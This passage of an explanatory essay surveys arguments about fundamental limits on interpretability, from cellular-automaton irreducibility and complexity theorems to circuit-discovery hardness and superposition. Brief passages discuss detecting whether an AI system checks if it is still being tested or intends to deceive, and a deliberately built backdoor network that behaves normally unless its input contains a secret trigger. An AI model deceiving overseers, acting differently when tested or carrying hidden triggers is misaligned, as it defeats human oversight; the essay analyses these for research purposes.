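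The comparison with the brain also drew objections from Beren, a commenter who had worked in neuroscience. He wrote that researchers know a network's full wiring, learning rule and training data, but don't know these for a brain. They can also read every activation exactly, change any of them, and repeat the experiment on an identical copy. He added that the brain project could have failed through ordinary mismanagement.

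In reply, the author told Beth that he agreed with everything she had said, and he told another critic that he expected interpretability to yield useful information, but slowly. He was now predicting the pace of research and no longer claiming a fundamental limit.

Part of his case survives, because even a complete account of an agent's internals won't tell us what situations it will meet, and some of those can't be staged. For example, he says researchers can't test what an AI would do in a world where someone has broken a widely used form of encryption. But this uncertainty is about the world, and would remain even if the agent were a short program that anyone could read.

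### What coarse-graining can recover

Israeli and Goldenfeld had already tested whether irreducibility rules out useful prediction. Physicists predict the pressure of a gas without following its molecules, and the two of them looked for something similar in cellular automata. They divided the row into blocks of N cells and replaced each block with a single cell, according to some rule P that discards detail. The result is a coarse-graining of automaton A if the coarse cells follow a rule B of their own:

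P(N steps of A) = one step of B on P(starting row)

They required that, for every starting row, running A for N steps and then discarding detail give exactly the same row as discarding detail first and then running B for one step.

Rule 146, which produces seemingly random patterns, is a good example. Under this rule, a cell becomes 1 when it and its two neighbours form 111, 100 or 001. Each block of three cells can be replaced by one coarse cell, which is 1 only if all three are 1. The coarse row then follows rule 128, in which a cell stays 1 only if both its neighbours are 1.

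Checking every possibility shows that 11111 is the only five-cell pattern that rule 146 turns into 111. A solid run of 1s can therefore only come from a run that was one cell longer at each end. For a three-cell block to be all 1s after three steps, all nine cells in and around it must have been 1s at the start. Rule 128 sets the same condition for three coarse cells. One aspect of an apparently chaotic process therefore has a short and complete explanation.

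Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules, including members of every class of complexity. The 16 they could not coarse-grain were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, and their variants with left and right swapped, 0 and 1 swapped, or both. They suspected that they had failed on these only because they lacked computing power, and in their longer paper they argued that almost every automaton can be coarse-grained at a large enough scale.

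Some of these successes are modest. Rule 110, the one with a proof of irreducibility, reduces to rule 0, in which every cell immediately becomes 0. The reduction works because rule 110 can never produce the block 01010, so a coarse cell that records only whether that block is present will be 0 at every step after the start. Israeli and Goldenfeld call this reduction trivial. Their other reductions of rule 110 kept most of the detail. One of them, for example, removed 6 of the 128 possible seven-cell blocks.

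The example of rule 146 has a similar weakness, because the coarse picture is exactly right but soon almost blank. If each starting cell is 0 or 1 with equal probability, one block in eight is solid at the start, one in 512 after one coarse step and one in 32,768 after two.

Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, used a faster search to look for coarse-grainings of the 16 rules for which the original method had found none. The original method tried every possible P, of which there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ for blocks of seven cells. Song and Grochow built P one value at a time and abandoned a partial choice as soon as it led to a contradiction. This let them search all block sizes up to seven on a laptop for coarse-grainings from one of the 256 rules to another. They found 56 new coarse-grainings, all with blocks of five or six cells, but none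 for the 16 rules. Whether those rules, which include Wolfram's best-known example, have any coarse-graining remains open.

Nobody chose neural networks by listing simple rules, so we can't apply the figure of 240 out of 256 to them. We can still apply the logical point that a process can be irreducible in detail and have a simple, accurate description at another level. Israeli and Goldenfeld give the example of an automaton in which every cell has two parts, one that follows rule 110 and one that follows rule 128. The whole automaton is irreducible, but ignoring the first part leaves a simple, non-trivial description of the second. A network could likewise have a readable part that is enough to answer the question someone is asking. Only a search inside actual networks can show whether they do.

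### How deep a forward pass goes

Shortcuts are most valuable for processes that run for a long time. The formula for rule 90 saves almost no work at row 5 but an enormous amount at row one million. A forward pass always stops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. The amount of computation needed to produce one token is therefore known before the run, and anyone with the weights can get the output by doing that computation.

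In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) made this limit on depth precise for transformers whose numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. According to the survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023), they proved that such transformers can solve only problems in a class called uniform TC⁰, and later tightened the result.

A problem is in TC⁰ if circuits of logic gates can solve it with a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. The number of gates may grow with the input, but no faster than some fixed power of its length. Besides AND, OR and NOT, the circuits may use gates that check whether most of their inputs are 1, and any gate can take any number of inputs. "Uniform" means that a simple procedure can write out the circuit for each input length. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extended the bound to precision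 far beyond practical levels, so rounding is probably not what keeps transformers inside the class.

Most theorists believe, though nobody has proved, that TC⁰ excludes many problems that an ordinary computer solves quickly by working step by step. If so, there are long computations that no transformer of fixed depth can finish in one pass for inputs of every length. A single forward pass is therefore not the open-ended process that Wolfram's definition describes.

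But a shallow computation can still be hard to understand. The bound limits the number of sequential steps but not the number of parallel operations. A run of rule 30 that always stops at row 100 also has a fixed depth, and stopping there doesn't supply a formula for row 100. The result rules out an unlimited chain of dependent steps as a source of opacity in a single pass, but the width of the computation, with billions of multiplications spread over a modest number of layers, could still be one.

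The bound no longer applies in the same way once a model generates many tokens, because each token becomes part of the input to the next pass. Suppose a model writes out rule 30 row by row. For each new cell it only needs to look up three earlier ones, which doesn't take many layers. The first thousand rows contain a million cells (1 + 3 + 5 and so on), so after a million passes the model has completed a chain of 999 dependent steps, and it can continue for as long as it can handle the text.

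A long answer can therefore involve irreducible computation. In this example, though, the model writes out every row, so a person can check any row against the previous one. The computation between one written result and the next is still opaque, and in 2026 researchers began to measure how long it can be in real models.

### Moves and outcomes

A proof that a certain network was irreducible would show that nobody can predict its output with much less work than running it. People might still be able to explain the output, because either prediction or explanation is often possible without the other. A person who runs a copy of a network can predict its output perfectly without explaining it. Conversely, the ecologists quoted in *The limited upside of interpretability* say that the behaviour of complex ecosystems "can often be readily deconstructed and explained in hindsight", even when nobody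 could have predicted it.

Erik, a commenter on that post, illustrated the difference with AlphaZero, a program that plays chess far better than any human. We can't predict its moves without running it, since anyone who could would play as well as it does. But we can predict that it will beat us, and we can explain why. It searches through possible continuations and prefers those that lead to positions it rates as likely wins. This explanation applies to all of its games, even though it lets us predict hardly any of its moves.

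Irreducibility doesn't rule out explanations of single chess moves either. "It gave up the bishop because every alternative lost the queen" is a good explanation, even though someone had to run the search to find it. An explanation of a network's output can likewise use the trace of its computation, as long as it picks out the few parts that made the difference. Wolfram's argument works only if no such selection exists because every step matters about equally. That may be true of rule 30, but he offers no evidence that it is true of language models.

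AlphaZero is an easy case, however, because people designed its search and know what it is for. Erik imagined a chess-playing network that had learned to search by itself. If researchers found a search procedure inside it, along with a part that gave high scores to winning positions, they could reasonably guess that it played well before seeing it play. He hoped the same approach might settle more important questions, such as whether an AI system is checking if it is still being tested. The post's author replied that an intention to deceive is probably too fine-grained a property of a network's internals for coarse methods to detect. Neither had evidence about this from a real network.

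Wolfram ends up with much the same question. He calls the pockets of reducibility an "important loophole" in his argument, and says that a science of machine learning depends on whether they line up with things we can measure and care about. Irreducibility guarantees that some questions about a system have no cheap answer, but it doesn't say which questions those are. (One direct test is whether estimates deduced from a network's weights can beat running it on samples, and researchers have since begun to try this.)

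### How training unfolds

In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) make a related argument about training. Learning opacity is their term for our lack of understanding of how a network's weights change as it learns. They attribute it to three properties that training shares with complex systems in nature.

The first is sensitivity to initial conditions. They illustrate it with the logistic map, a simple model of population growth in which each value is 4x(1 − x), where x is the previous value. Starting from 0.51 gives a tenth value of about 0.530, while starting from 0.52 gives about 0.996. They argue that network training is sensitive mainly to the distribution from which one draws the starting weights. They cite an experiment in which a network learned its task with one such distribution and failed completely with another that differed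 in a single parameter.

The second property is feedback. Each weight's next change depends on the slope of the loss. That slope depends on all the other weights, which are changing too. The third is sensitivity to context, which here means the training data and their order. In one study they cite, an invisible change to a single training image reversed a network's predictions for 16 out of 30 test images.

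Stein and Raidl conclude that some sources of opacity may be irreducible, since removing them would fundamentally change how networks learn. They use "irreducible" in its ordinary sense, not Wolfram's. They also acknowledge that a researcher with the code, the data and the settings has a complete and exact description of training, which nobody has for the weather. But the researcher still cannot say even roughly how training will go without trying it.

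That ability can improve. One of their own sources, a 2010 paper by Glorot and Bengio, linked slow learning under some distributions of starting weights to saturated neurons. A saturated neuron's output barely responds to changes in its input, so the weights feeding into it hardly move. Engineers can use this short explanation of a sensitive process when they choose starting weights.

The argument also applies only to training, and unpredictable training doesn't by itself make the finished network harder to understand. Stein and Raidl expect that a better understanding of training would probably help with the finished network too, and they suggest looking for the right level of coarse-graining. In their example from ecology, nobody can write a useful formula for the fate of each predator and prey animal, but a pair of equations describes how the two populations rise and fall.

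## Proofs that limit explanations, 2019–2026

Two equations can describe thousands of predators and prey only because the populations follow a pattern. Most mathematical functions follow no pattern, as a simple counting argument shows. Since 2019, several papers have used such arguments to claim that an explanation of a capable AI system must be either very long or partly wrong. Other papers concern a different kind of opacity, in which a short explanation may exist but takes too long to find.

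### Why most functions have no short description

A function's Kolmogorov complexity is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. This length depends little on the choice of programming language, because a translator between two languages has a fixed length and adds no more than that to any program. Kolmogorov complexity is a property of the function, so the two-neuron and four-neuron networks for distance, which compute the same function, have the same complexity.

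There are 2¹⁰²⁴ functions that take ten bits and return yes or no, because each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible inputs can get either answer. The number of descriptions of at most 100 bits is 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2¹⁰⁰, which is just under 2¹⁰¹. Even if each described a different function, they would cover fewer than one function in 2⁹²³. Descriptions of up to 1,000 bits, only 24 fewer than it takes to list every answer, would still cover fewer than one function in eight million.

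So almost every function of this kind has no description much shorter than the full list of its answers. But the argument doesn't identify those functions, and no general procedure can, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. We can prove that a function is simple by finding a short program that computes it, but such a program may exist even if nobody has found one.

The functions people want are also far from typical. One of the 2¹⁰²⁴ functions tests whether the input has more 1s than 0s, and those few words describe it completely. Networks that generalise have learned regularities, so we can't treat them as random draws from all possible functions.

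### Random integers and mortgage decisions

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, applies the counting argument to decisions by AI systems. He calls a decision unexplainable if no explanation of it is both completely accurate and comprehensible. He represents a decision, together with the model and data behind it, as a large integer, and treats an accurate explanation as a compressed version of that integer. No method can compress every integer without losing information, so he concludes that some decisions of a superintelligent system will never be explainable. He accepts that simple systems, such as a tic-tac-toe program, are explainable.

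The conclusion doesn't follow, because none of the incompressible integers might represent an AI system's decisions. Yampolskiy considers a system that makes only decisions it can explain, and replies that such a system would not make the best decisions. That is true only if some of the best decisions have no short explanation, which is what he set out to prove.

His main example is a network that uses a hundred facts about an applicant to decide on a mortgage. A list of all hundred facts and all the weights would be useless to the applicant. An explanation that gave only the top one or two facts would be inaccurate, he says, because the others also contributed.

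Sometimes, though, two facts are enough to explain a decision. Suppose a model adds up points and approves any applicant whose total is above zero. If two facts contribute −10 between them, and the other 98 can never contribute more than +7 in total, those two facts completely explain the rejection, because nothing else about the applicant could have changed it. Another applicant's rejection may depend on dozens of small contributions and have no such short explanation. How often each case occurs depends on the model, and we can't determine it by counting integers.

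Yampolskiy also argues that some accurate explanations would be too hard for any human to understand, much as quantum physics is too hard for a small child. This claim is about human ability and is similar to the worry about alien concepts. His compression argument does not support it.

### The Complexity Gap theorem

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, made the trade-off between length and accuracy more precise. He treats an explanation as a simpler function g that stands in for a model f, and measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity. His Complexity Gap theorem says that if g is simpler than f by more than a fixed constant, then g and f differ on at least one input.

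The proof is short. Suppose g agreed with f on every input. Then they would be the same function, and the shortest program for g would also compute f. So f could not be more complex than g, which contradicts the assumption that it is.

This is sound, but it does little more than restate the definition. It guarantees only one disagreement, possibly on an input that nobody will ever use. It also doesn't limit explanations of a simple function, however large the network that computes it.

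A more useful result would give the minimum number of errors a short explanation must make. Rao claims that for almost all random yes/no functions, any explanation even slightly shorter than the full list of answers is wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. But his proof works only for explanations shorter than about 18% of the list, and some longer ones make fewer errors. Suppose we store 900 of 1,024 random answers and say "no" for the other 124. About half of those guesses will be right, leaving about 62 errors, or 6% of inputs. The program that looks up the stored answers takes some extra bits, but these become negligible for longer lists.

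Information theory gives the correct price. For a long list of random answers, an explanation that gets a fraction e of them wrong needs about 1 − h(e) bits per answer, where

h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e).

Scaled to 1,024 answers, the figures are roughly as follows:

| Share of answers wrong | Bits needed |
| --- | --- |
| None | 1,024 |
| 1% | 941 |
| 5% | 731 |
| 10% | 544 |
| 25% | 193 |

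Even for a function with no pattern, we can nearly halve the length of the explanation by accepting errors on a tenth of the inputs. Random functions are the worst case, so a function with patterns never needs a longer explanation than this and may need a much shorter one.

Some of Rao's other results are more hopeful. One way to explain a smooth function is to divide the space of inputs into small boxes and record one value for each box. With 1,000 inputs and ten divisions of each, that takes 10¹⁰⁰⁰ boxes. But if real data lie close to a ten-dimensional surface, only about 10¹⁰ boxes will contain any data. Many functions can also be explained without boxes. For example, the average of 1,000 numbers is a smooth function with a very short description.

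An explanation can also be much shorter if it covers only inputs close to a particular one. Within a small enough neighbourhood, "the output stays about the same" is accurate. Rao's claim that the length of a local explanation grows only with the logarithm of the neighbourhood's size can't be true in general, because a large enough neighbourhood contains every input, making the explanation global.

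He also concludes that no regulatory framework can simultaneously pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error. The proof measures error at the worst input, so for a model that answers yes or no, a single wrong answer counts as non-negligible error. The theorem therefore doesn't constrain a regulator who could tolerate an explanation that fails once in a million cases.

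### Four conditions that conflict

A stronger argument would connect the length of an explanation to the task a model performs. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, attempt this with what they call a quadrilemma. They prove that four conditions cannot all hold:

- the task is complex;
- the AI performs it well;
- the explanation is interpretable, for which it must at least be short;
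- the explanation is completely faithful, meaning that a fixed program could use it to compute the probability of every possible output to any precision.

Apart from some small terms, their inequality says that on average

surprise + length of explanation ≥ complexity of the right answer.

Surprise measures how little probability the model gave to the right answer. It is one bit for a probability of 1/2 and ten bits for 1/1,024. The complexity of the right answer is the length of the shortest program that produces it from the question.

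The inequality makes sense if we treat the explanation as part of a compressed file. Someone with the question and a completely faithful explanation can work out the model's probabilities and use them to encode the right answer in about as many bits as the surprise. The explanation and the code together describe the answer, so their combined length can't be less than the length of the answer's shortest description.

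Suppose the right answer has a complexity of 1,000 bits and the model gives it a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰. The surprise is 200 bits, so a completely faithful explanation of the model's behaviour on that question needs at least about 800 bits. At seven bits per character, that is 114 characters, or about one sentence. The inequality can never require an explanation much longer than the answer, because one way to describe an answer is to write it out. For a single question, the quadrilemma therefore doesn't rule out explanations of readable length.

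The inequality restricts an explanation of the whole model more, which we can see by treating a long list of questions as one input. If a model can reliably name every capital in the world, a complete explanation of it has to include the list of capitals in some form. The same goes for the many other facts that a language model can state. This part of the explanation's length is fundamental, though a long list of facts is not especially hard to understand.

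Complexity can also come from variety. If the task is to produce a random string of 1,000 bits, the string chosen as the right answer will usually have a complexity of about 1,000 bits. But even a perfect model has a surprise of 1,000 bits, because nothing predicts which string will count as right. The inequality then sets no minimum length for the explanation, which can be as short as "choose at random". Suzuki and Wang acknowledge the objection that surprise might account for the whole bound, and reply that this is not true in general. They also accept that nobody can compute the complexity term for a real task. They think no short program handles language well because text generators performed poorly before large language models.

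Based on the theorem, they recommend giving up complete faithfulness and explaining only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use. Most interpretability researchers already aim for partial explanations, so the theorem does not count against their work.

### An argument from expert systems

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, makes the much bolder claim that the valuable capabilities of large language models are the ones that rules can't capture. Cheng argues that if a model could be fully explained, some set of human-readable rules would describe its behaviour on every input. That set would be equivalent to an expert system, a program made of if-then rules that engineers in the 1980s wrote after interviewing specialists. But history has shown that expert systems are strictly weaker than language models, which contradicts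 the assumption that the model could be fully explained.

The argument is invalid because "expert system" first means every possible set of readable rules, and then only the systems people managed to write. We could use the same reasoning to prove that nobody can fully describe a modern car in technical drawings. If someone could, a factory could build the car from them, but the cars factories built from drawings in 1920 were slower than modern ones.

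Every language model can be matched by some set of rules. Yampolskiy points out that we could in principle turn any neural network into an enormous decision tree of "if" statements, which people could read but not understand. Cheng could reply that only rules people can understand should count, but would then need separate support for the claim that no such rules match a language model. The failure of one method of writing rules isn't enough to show that.

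Even a valid contradiction would show only that rules can't capture everything a model does, not that the part they miss is the valuable part.

Cheng supports the argument with a theory that experts can't put their skill into words because language and rules are discrete, whereas skill involves many continuous variables that all depend on one another. Cheng's example is Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*, whose every cut depends on the angle of his wrist, the force he applies and the gap between the bones. But a language model runs on a digital computer, which stores each weight and activation in a fixed number of bits, so its computation is discrete too. Short equations can also describe continuous variables that depend on one another, such as the sizes of predator and prey populations.

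The history of expert systems shows that people are bad at writing down what experts know, but the builders of those systems had only interviews to work from and couldn't inspect a trained network that already had the skill.

### A terabyte in a paragraph

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott made the point about length informally in a 2025 essay that also criticised interpretability's track record. They argued that nobody can reduce a terabyte of weights to a paragraph without losing the edge cases. A paragraph of a thousand characters takes up about a kilobyte, which is a billionth of a terabyte.

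A paragraph is surely too short to explain a large network fully, but file size is a poor measure of how much an explanation has to contain. Some networks work almost as well after 95% of their weights are removed. AlphaZero is a more extreme case. It learned chess by playing against itself, so the rules of chess, the training program and the starting random numbers are enough to reproduce all its weights (if the computer does the arithmetic in the same order). The function it computes therefore has a description much shorter than the file of weights, but we can learn almost nothing from that description about why AlphaZero made a particular move, such as giving up a bishop.

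The length of a description therefore doesn't determine whether it is useful or clear. Nobody can reduce an encyclopedia to a paragraph without losing most of it, but we don't call encyclopedias opaque, because a reader with a question can find the right page. An explanation of a language model might also be long but easy to search. Even if it were too long for any person to read, it might be useful to a program that could check it.

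The remark about edge cases is more serious, because a summary that is right about a model's usual behaviour may leave out a rare input on which the model does something dangerous. A guarantee for every input allows no errors, so the length theorems apply to it in full.

### Questions that are hard to answer

The second group of results concerns search. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most experts believe no such method exists, which would mean that any exact method takes impractically long on some large cases.

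Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, used this theory to compare three kinds of model that give yes/no answers. A perceptron adds up weighted inputs and checks whether the total reaches a threshold. A free binary decision diagram is a generalised decision tree that never tests the same input twice on one path. The third kind is a multilayer network of ReLU neurons. They asked how hard it is to answer four questions about a model's verdict:

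| Question | Decision diagram | Perceptron | Multilayer network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Could changing at most k inputs reverse the verdict? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Do some k or fewer of the inputs guarantee the verdict? | Fast methods unlikely (NP-complete) | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does this particular set of inputs guarantee the verdict? | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| If some inputs are fixed, how many settings of the rest give "yes"? | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

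An NP-complete problem is NP-hard, but a "yes" answer is quick to check once someone supplies the solution. For a coNP-complete problem, a "no" answer is quick to check, usually with a counterexample. Theorists believe the other two classes in the table, Σ₂ᵖ and #P, are harder still.

Multilayer networks are hard to analyze because ReLU neurons can carry out logic. If x and y are each 0 or 1, then ReLU(x + y − 1) computes "x and y", 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y) computes "x or y", and 1 − x computes "not x". These operations are enough to build any logic puzzle into a network that outputs 1 for a correct solution and 0 for anything else. If the network outputs 0 for some input, finding out whether any change to that input would produce a 1 means finding out whether the puzzle has a solution.

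These results agree with the common view that networks are harder to explain than trees or linear models. But the difficulty of answering the questions doesn't exactly track how readable a model is, since one of the questions is hard for decision diagrams and another is hard for perceptrons. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their notion of interpretability is the right one. In a finer analysis, they found questions that are harder to answer for deep networks than for shallow ones.

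The results also concern exact answers. Counting how many settings make a network answer "yes" is #P-complete, but we can estimate the proportion by trying 10,000 random settings. The estimate will be within one percentage point of the true proportion about 95% of the time.

### The search for circuits

Finding a circuit inside a network raises similar problems. In the four-neuron distance network, we could switch off the last two neurons together because their contributions, 49 and −49, sum to zero. A larger network might have a thousand neurons in one hidden layer, all with different contributions. For a given input, we can switch off a group of them without changing the output exactly when their contributions sum to zero. Finding out whether such a group exists is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete.

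Even so, a computer can often solve the problem. If every contribution is a whole number between −999 and 999, there are only about two million possible totals, and a program can keep track of which ones the contributions can add up to. The problem becomes hard when the contributions have many digits. It is easier if the network only has to give the same yes/no answer, because we can then keep the neurons that contribute most towards that answer.

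*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proved that many versions of the search for circuits in multilayer networks are intractable, including some that accept an approximate answer. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) had reported a similar proof in the talk *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*. They found that working out how a system functions from its parts stays hard even after many other obstacles are removed, and that approximating the answer is also hard.

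Some weaker goals are easy. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, illustrate the differences with a toy network that takes two bits, x₁ and x₂. Its six components compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ ⊕ x₂, x₁ ⊕ x₂ and x₂ ⊕ x₂, where ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Combining all six with ⊕ gives x₂, because everything else cancels. Several circuits also give x₂, and they are minimal in different senses:

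| Kind of circuit | What must break it | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular component | The first five components |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component | The first three |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components | The second and fourth |
| Smallest | No smaller circuit works | The first alone |

A method from Adolfi and colleagues, which Hadad and colleagues also describe, finds a quasi-minimal circuit by repeated halving. The full network passes the test and an empty circuit fails, so the method tests a circuit halfway between them, then keeps halving the gap between a circuit that passes and a smaller one that fails. With a million components, this takes about twenty tests. The guarantee is weak because only one component in the resulting circuit has to be essential. The rest may be unnecessary, as four of the five are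 in the example.

Each test can be costly too, if the circuit has to match the network on a whole range of inputs and not just on a sample. Hadad and colleagues used verification software, which can prove limits on a network's output across a continuous region of inputs. They fed the same input to a network and a candidate circuit, and asked the software to prove that the two outputs would stay close throughout a small region around some given images. Their program then went through the components one at a time and removed each one only if the proof still succeeded. For comparison, they ran the same procedure with a test on sampled inputs in place of the proof. The average results for circuits in four small vision networks were:

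| Images | Sampled: time | Sampled: size | Sampled: robust | Proved: time | Proved: size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.23 s | 16.5 | 46.5% | 2,971 s | 19.2 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.31 s | 12.6 | 19.2% | 612 s | 15.8 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.11 s | 28.9 | 27.6% | 991 s | 29.6 |
| TaxiNet (runway images) | 0.01 s | 5.8 | 9.5% | 180 s | 6.8 |

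The proved circuits were all robust by design, meaning that they matched the network throughout the region, yet they were only slightly larger than the sampled ones. Most of the sampled circuits failed somewhere in the region, so circuits that researchers have checked only on examples may fail on other inputs.

The same work also shows that a worst-case proof need not describe the networks people have. Hadad and colleagues calculated a lower limit on the size of any circuit that would pass their test. In some runs, their simple one-at-a-time method found a circuit of exactly that size, the smallest possible, even though no fast method is likely to do so for every network. However, they acknowledge that verification software can't yet handle state-of-the-art models. A proved circuit also shows which parts of a network matter, but it does not show what those parts do.

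Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, studied the related problem of whether a system could do without some of its inputs. When the system is a compact logic circuit, checking that one input is never needed is coNP-complete. But the check was practical for one of the paper's examples, a decision tree that classifies handwritten digits, because Simas could compare the tree's branches instead of going through every possible input. The tree reads sixteen blocks of an image, each with four possible values, so there are more than four billion possible inputs. Eleven blocks were enough to reproduce all its answers on 510 test images, but fifteen were needed to reproduce them on all possible inputs.

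The choice of model therefore made an otherwise hard question easy, as we would expect if this kind of opacity results partly from engineering choices. The hardness results show only that no fast method is likely to work for every network, and the hard cases in such proofs are usually networks built to contain a hard computational problem. The results do not cover every network that is good at some task, as a proof of fundamental opacity would have to.

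Training may never produce such networks, but a person could build one on purpose. For example, a network could behave normally unless its input contains the two prime factors of a certain very large number. Someone with the weights might find the part that multiplies two numbers and checks the result, and could then explain exactly how the trigger works, but they would still have no practical way to find the input that activates it.

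## Superposition: how networks pack many features into few neurons, from 2022

Polysemantic neurons are a much more common source of opacity than triggers that someone builds on purpose. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things, such as a particular compound word and some unconnected phrases. Since 2022 the leading explanation has been superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. If networks can't perform well without superposition, part of their opacity is fixed, at least for anyone who tries to read them neuron by neuron.

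### Nearly perpendicular directions

Suppose a layer represents each feature as a vector of length 1 in the space of its activations. To read off a feature, we multiply each activation by the matching coordinate of the feature's vector and add up the results. If another feature is also on, it changes this reading by the overlap between the two vectors, the cosine of the angle between them. Perpendicular vectors have an overlap of 0, so neither feature changes the other's reading. But a space of m dimensions contains at most m mutually perpendicular directions.

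A high-dimensional space has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than exactly perpendicular ones. A standard argument about random directions guarantees that 1,000 dimensions can hold about 22,000 directions with no two overlapping by more than 0.2. In 2,000 dimensions, the guaranteed number is about 485 million. For any fixed limit on the overlap, the number of directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

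The overlaps still matter when many features are on together. Ten features that each overlap an eleventh by 0.2 can add up to a false reading of 2, twice what the eleventh would give if it were fully on. Better placement can't remove the overlaps altogether. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives a formula by which some pair among 22,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions must overlap by at least 0.03. Packing is therefore safest when few features are on at once.

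### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues tested whether training would find such an arrangement in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Each input x was a list of n features. Each feature was 0 with probability S, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network had to squeeze the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then restore it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature. Wᵀ reads the features back along the same directions, and b is a list of constants called biases. The loss was the squared error, with each feature weighted by its importance Iᵢ:

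L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

In one experiment, a network had to represent 20 features in five dimensions, and each feature was 30% less important than the one before. Without ReLU, the network always learned the five most important features and ignored the rest. With ReLU, it did the same when every feature was always on. As the features became rarer, it represented more of them, first by placing some in pairs that pointed in opposite directions.

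If a network has only two dimensions for five features, we can draw how it represents them. When the features were common, the network represented the two most important in perpendicular directions and left out the other three. When each feature was 0 in 80% of inputs, it represented four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, all five pointed to the corners of a pentagon.

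Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so they overlap by cos 72° = 0.31. The others overlap by cos 144° = −0.81. If feature 1 is fully on, its own reading is 1, its two neighbours read 0.31 and the remaining two read −0.81. ReLU turns the negative readings into 0, and a bias of −0.31 removes the two false positives, though it also lowers feature 1 to 0.69. The same bias gives these results:

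| Features on | Readings of features 1 to 5 | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31, 1.31, −0.50, −1.62, −0.50 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.50, −0.50 | 0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0 |

The last row shows a serious mistake. The directions of features 1 and 3 add up to a shorter arrow in the direction of feature 2, so the output contains feature 2 and neither of the features that were on.

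Whether the pentagon is worthwhile depends on how often this happens. Suppose all five features are equally important, and each is independently either off or fully on. We can compare the pentagon's average squared error with that of a network that keeps two features perfectly and guesses the average value for the other three:

| Chance that each feature is on | Non-empty inputs with two or more on | Error with two features kept | Error with the pentagon |
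| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 84% | 0.75 | 1.47 |
| 10% | 20% | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| 1% | 2% | 0.030 | 0.006 |

For common features, the pentagon is about twice as bad as dropping three of the five features, but for rare ones it is about five times better. This advantage depends on ReLU. About 87% of the total squared overlap in the pentagon comes from negative overlaps, which cause no error under ReLU when only one feature is on. In a linear network they would also cause errors, and representing more features than dimensions would never help.

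The pentagon also shows why packed neurons are hard to read. If the two dimensions are neurons and feature 1 points along the first, that neuron's activation is 0.31 when feature 2 is on, when feature 5 is on, or when feature 1 is on at 31% of full strength. The second neuron's activation is 0.95, −0.95 or 0 in these three cases, so the two activations together distinguish them, but neither neuron represents a single feature.

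Elhage and colleagues suggest that real networks may be noisily simulating much larger ones in which every feature has its own neuron. They add that it is very unclear how much of their toy-model result applies to real networks.

### How much of the packing is forced

If features outnumber dimensions, some of them must overlap. But engineers choose the number of dimensions, so this alone doesn't make the overlap fundamental.

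In Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"*, Dean Ball argues that a model has to compress because the world contains far more discrete pieces of information than the model has parameters. He writes that "the compression that a neural network does is its intelligence". A model with a separate unit for every piece of information would merely mirror its training data.

This treats two kinds of compression as one. The two-neuron distance network compresses the answers for every pair of numbers into a simple rule, and its neurons don't share features. Superposition is a second step, in which a network fits its learned features into fewer neurons. A network with a neuron for each feature could still learn all the rules, so it would not have to be a copy of its data.

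Giving each feature its own neuron would take much more compute, though. A full matrix of weights between two layers of 10,000 neurons has 100 million entries, and between two layers of a million neurons it has a trillion. Most of the million neurons would be inactive on any one input, but a standard dense network computes every neuron every time. *Toy Models of Superposition* suggests that if compute depended only on active neurons, dedicated neurons would need no more of it than shared ones, so mixture-of-experts models should have less superposition. Shi and colleagues found no direct test of this prediction. If it is right, networks pack features together partly because of how engineers build them.

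A layer also has to compute with its features, which takes more room than storing them. Adler and Shavit (2024), whose work Shi and colleagues describe, studied networks that check whether both features in given pairs are on. They considered a general design that could compute any ordered list of such checks, depending on its weights. For a million checks, the weights need about 18 million bits to distinguish all the possible orderings. At one bit per weight, a single square matrix holding those bits would be about 4,300 neurons wide. Adler and Shavit constructed packed networks whose width is close to the theoretical minimum, whereas a network with one neuron per check would need a million neurons.

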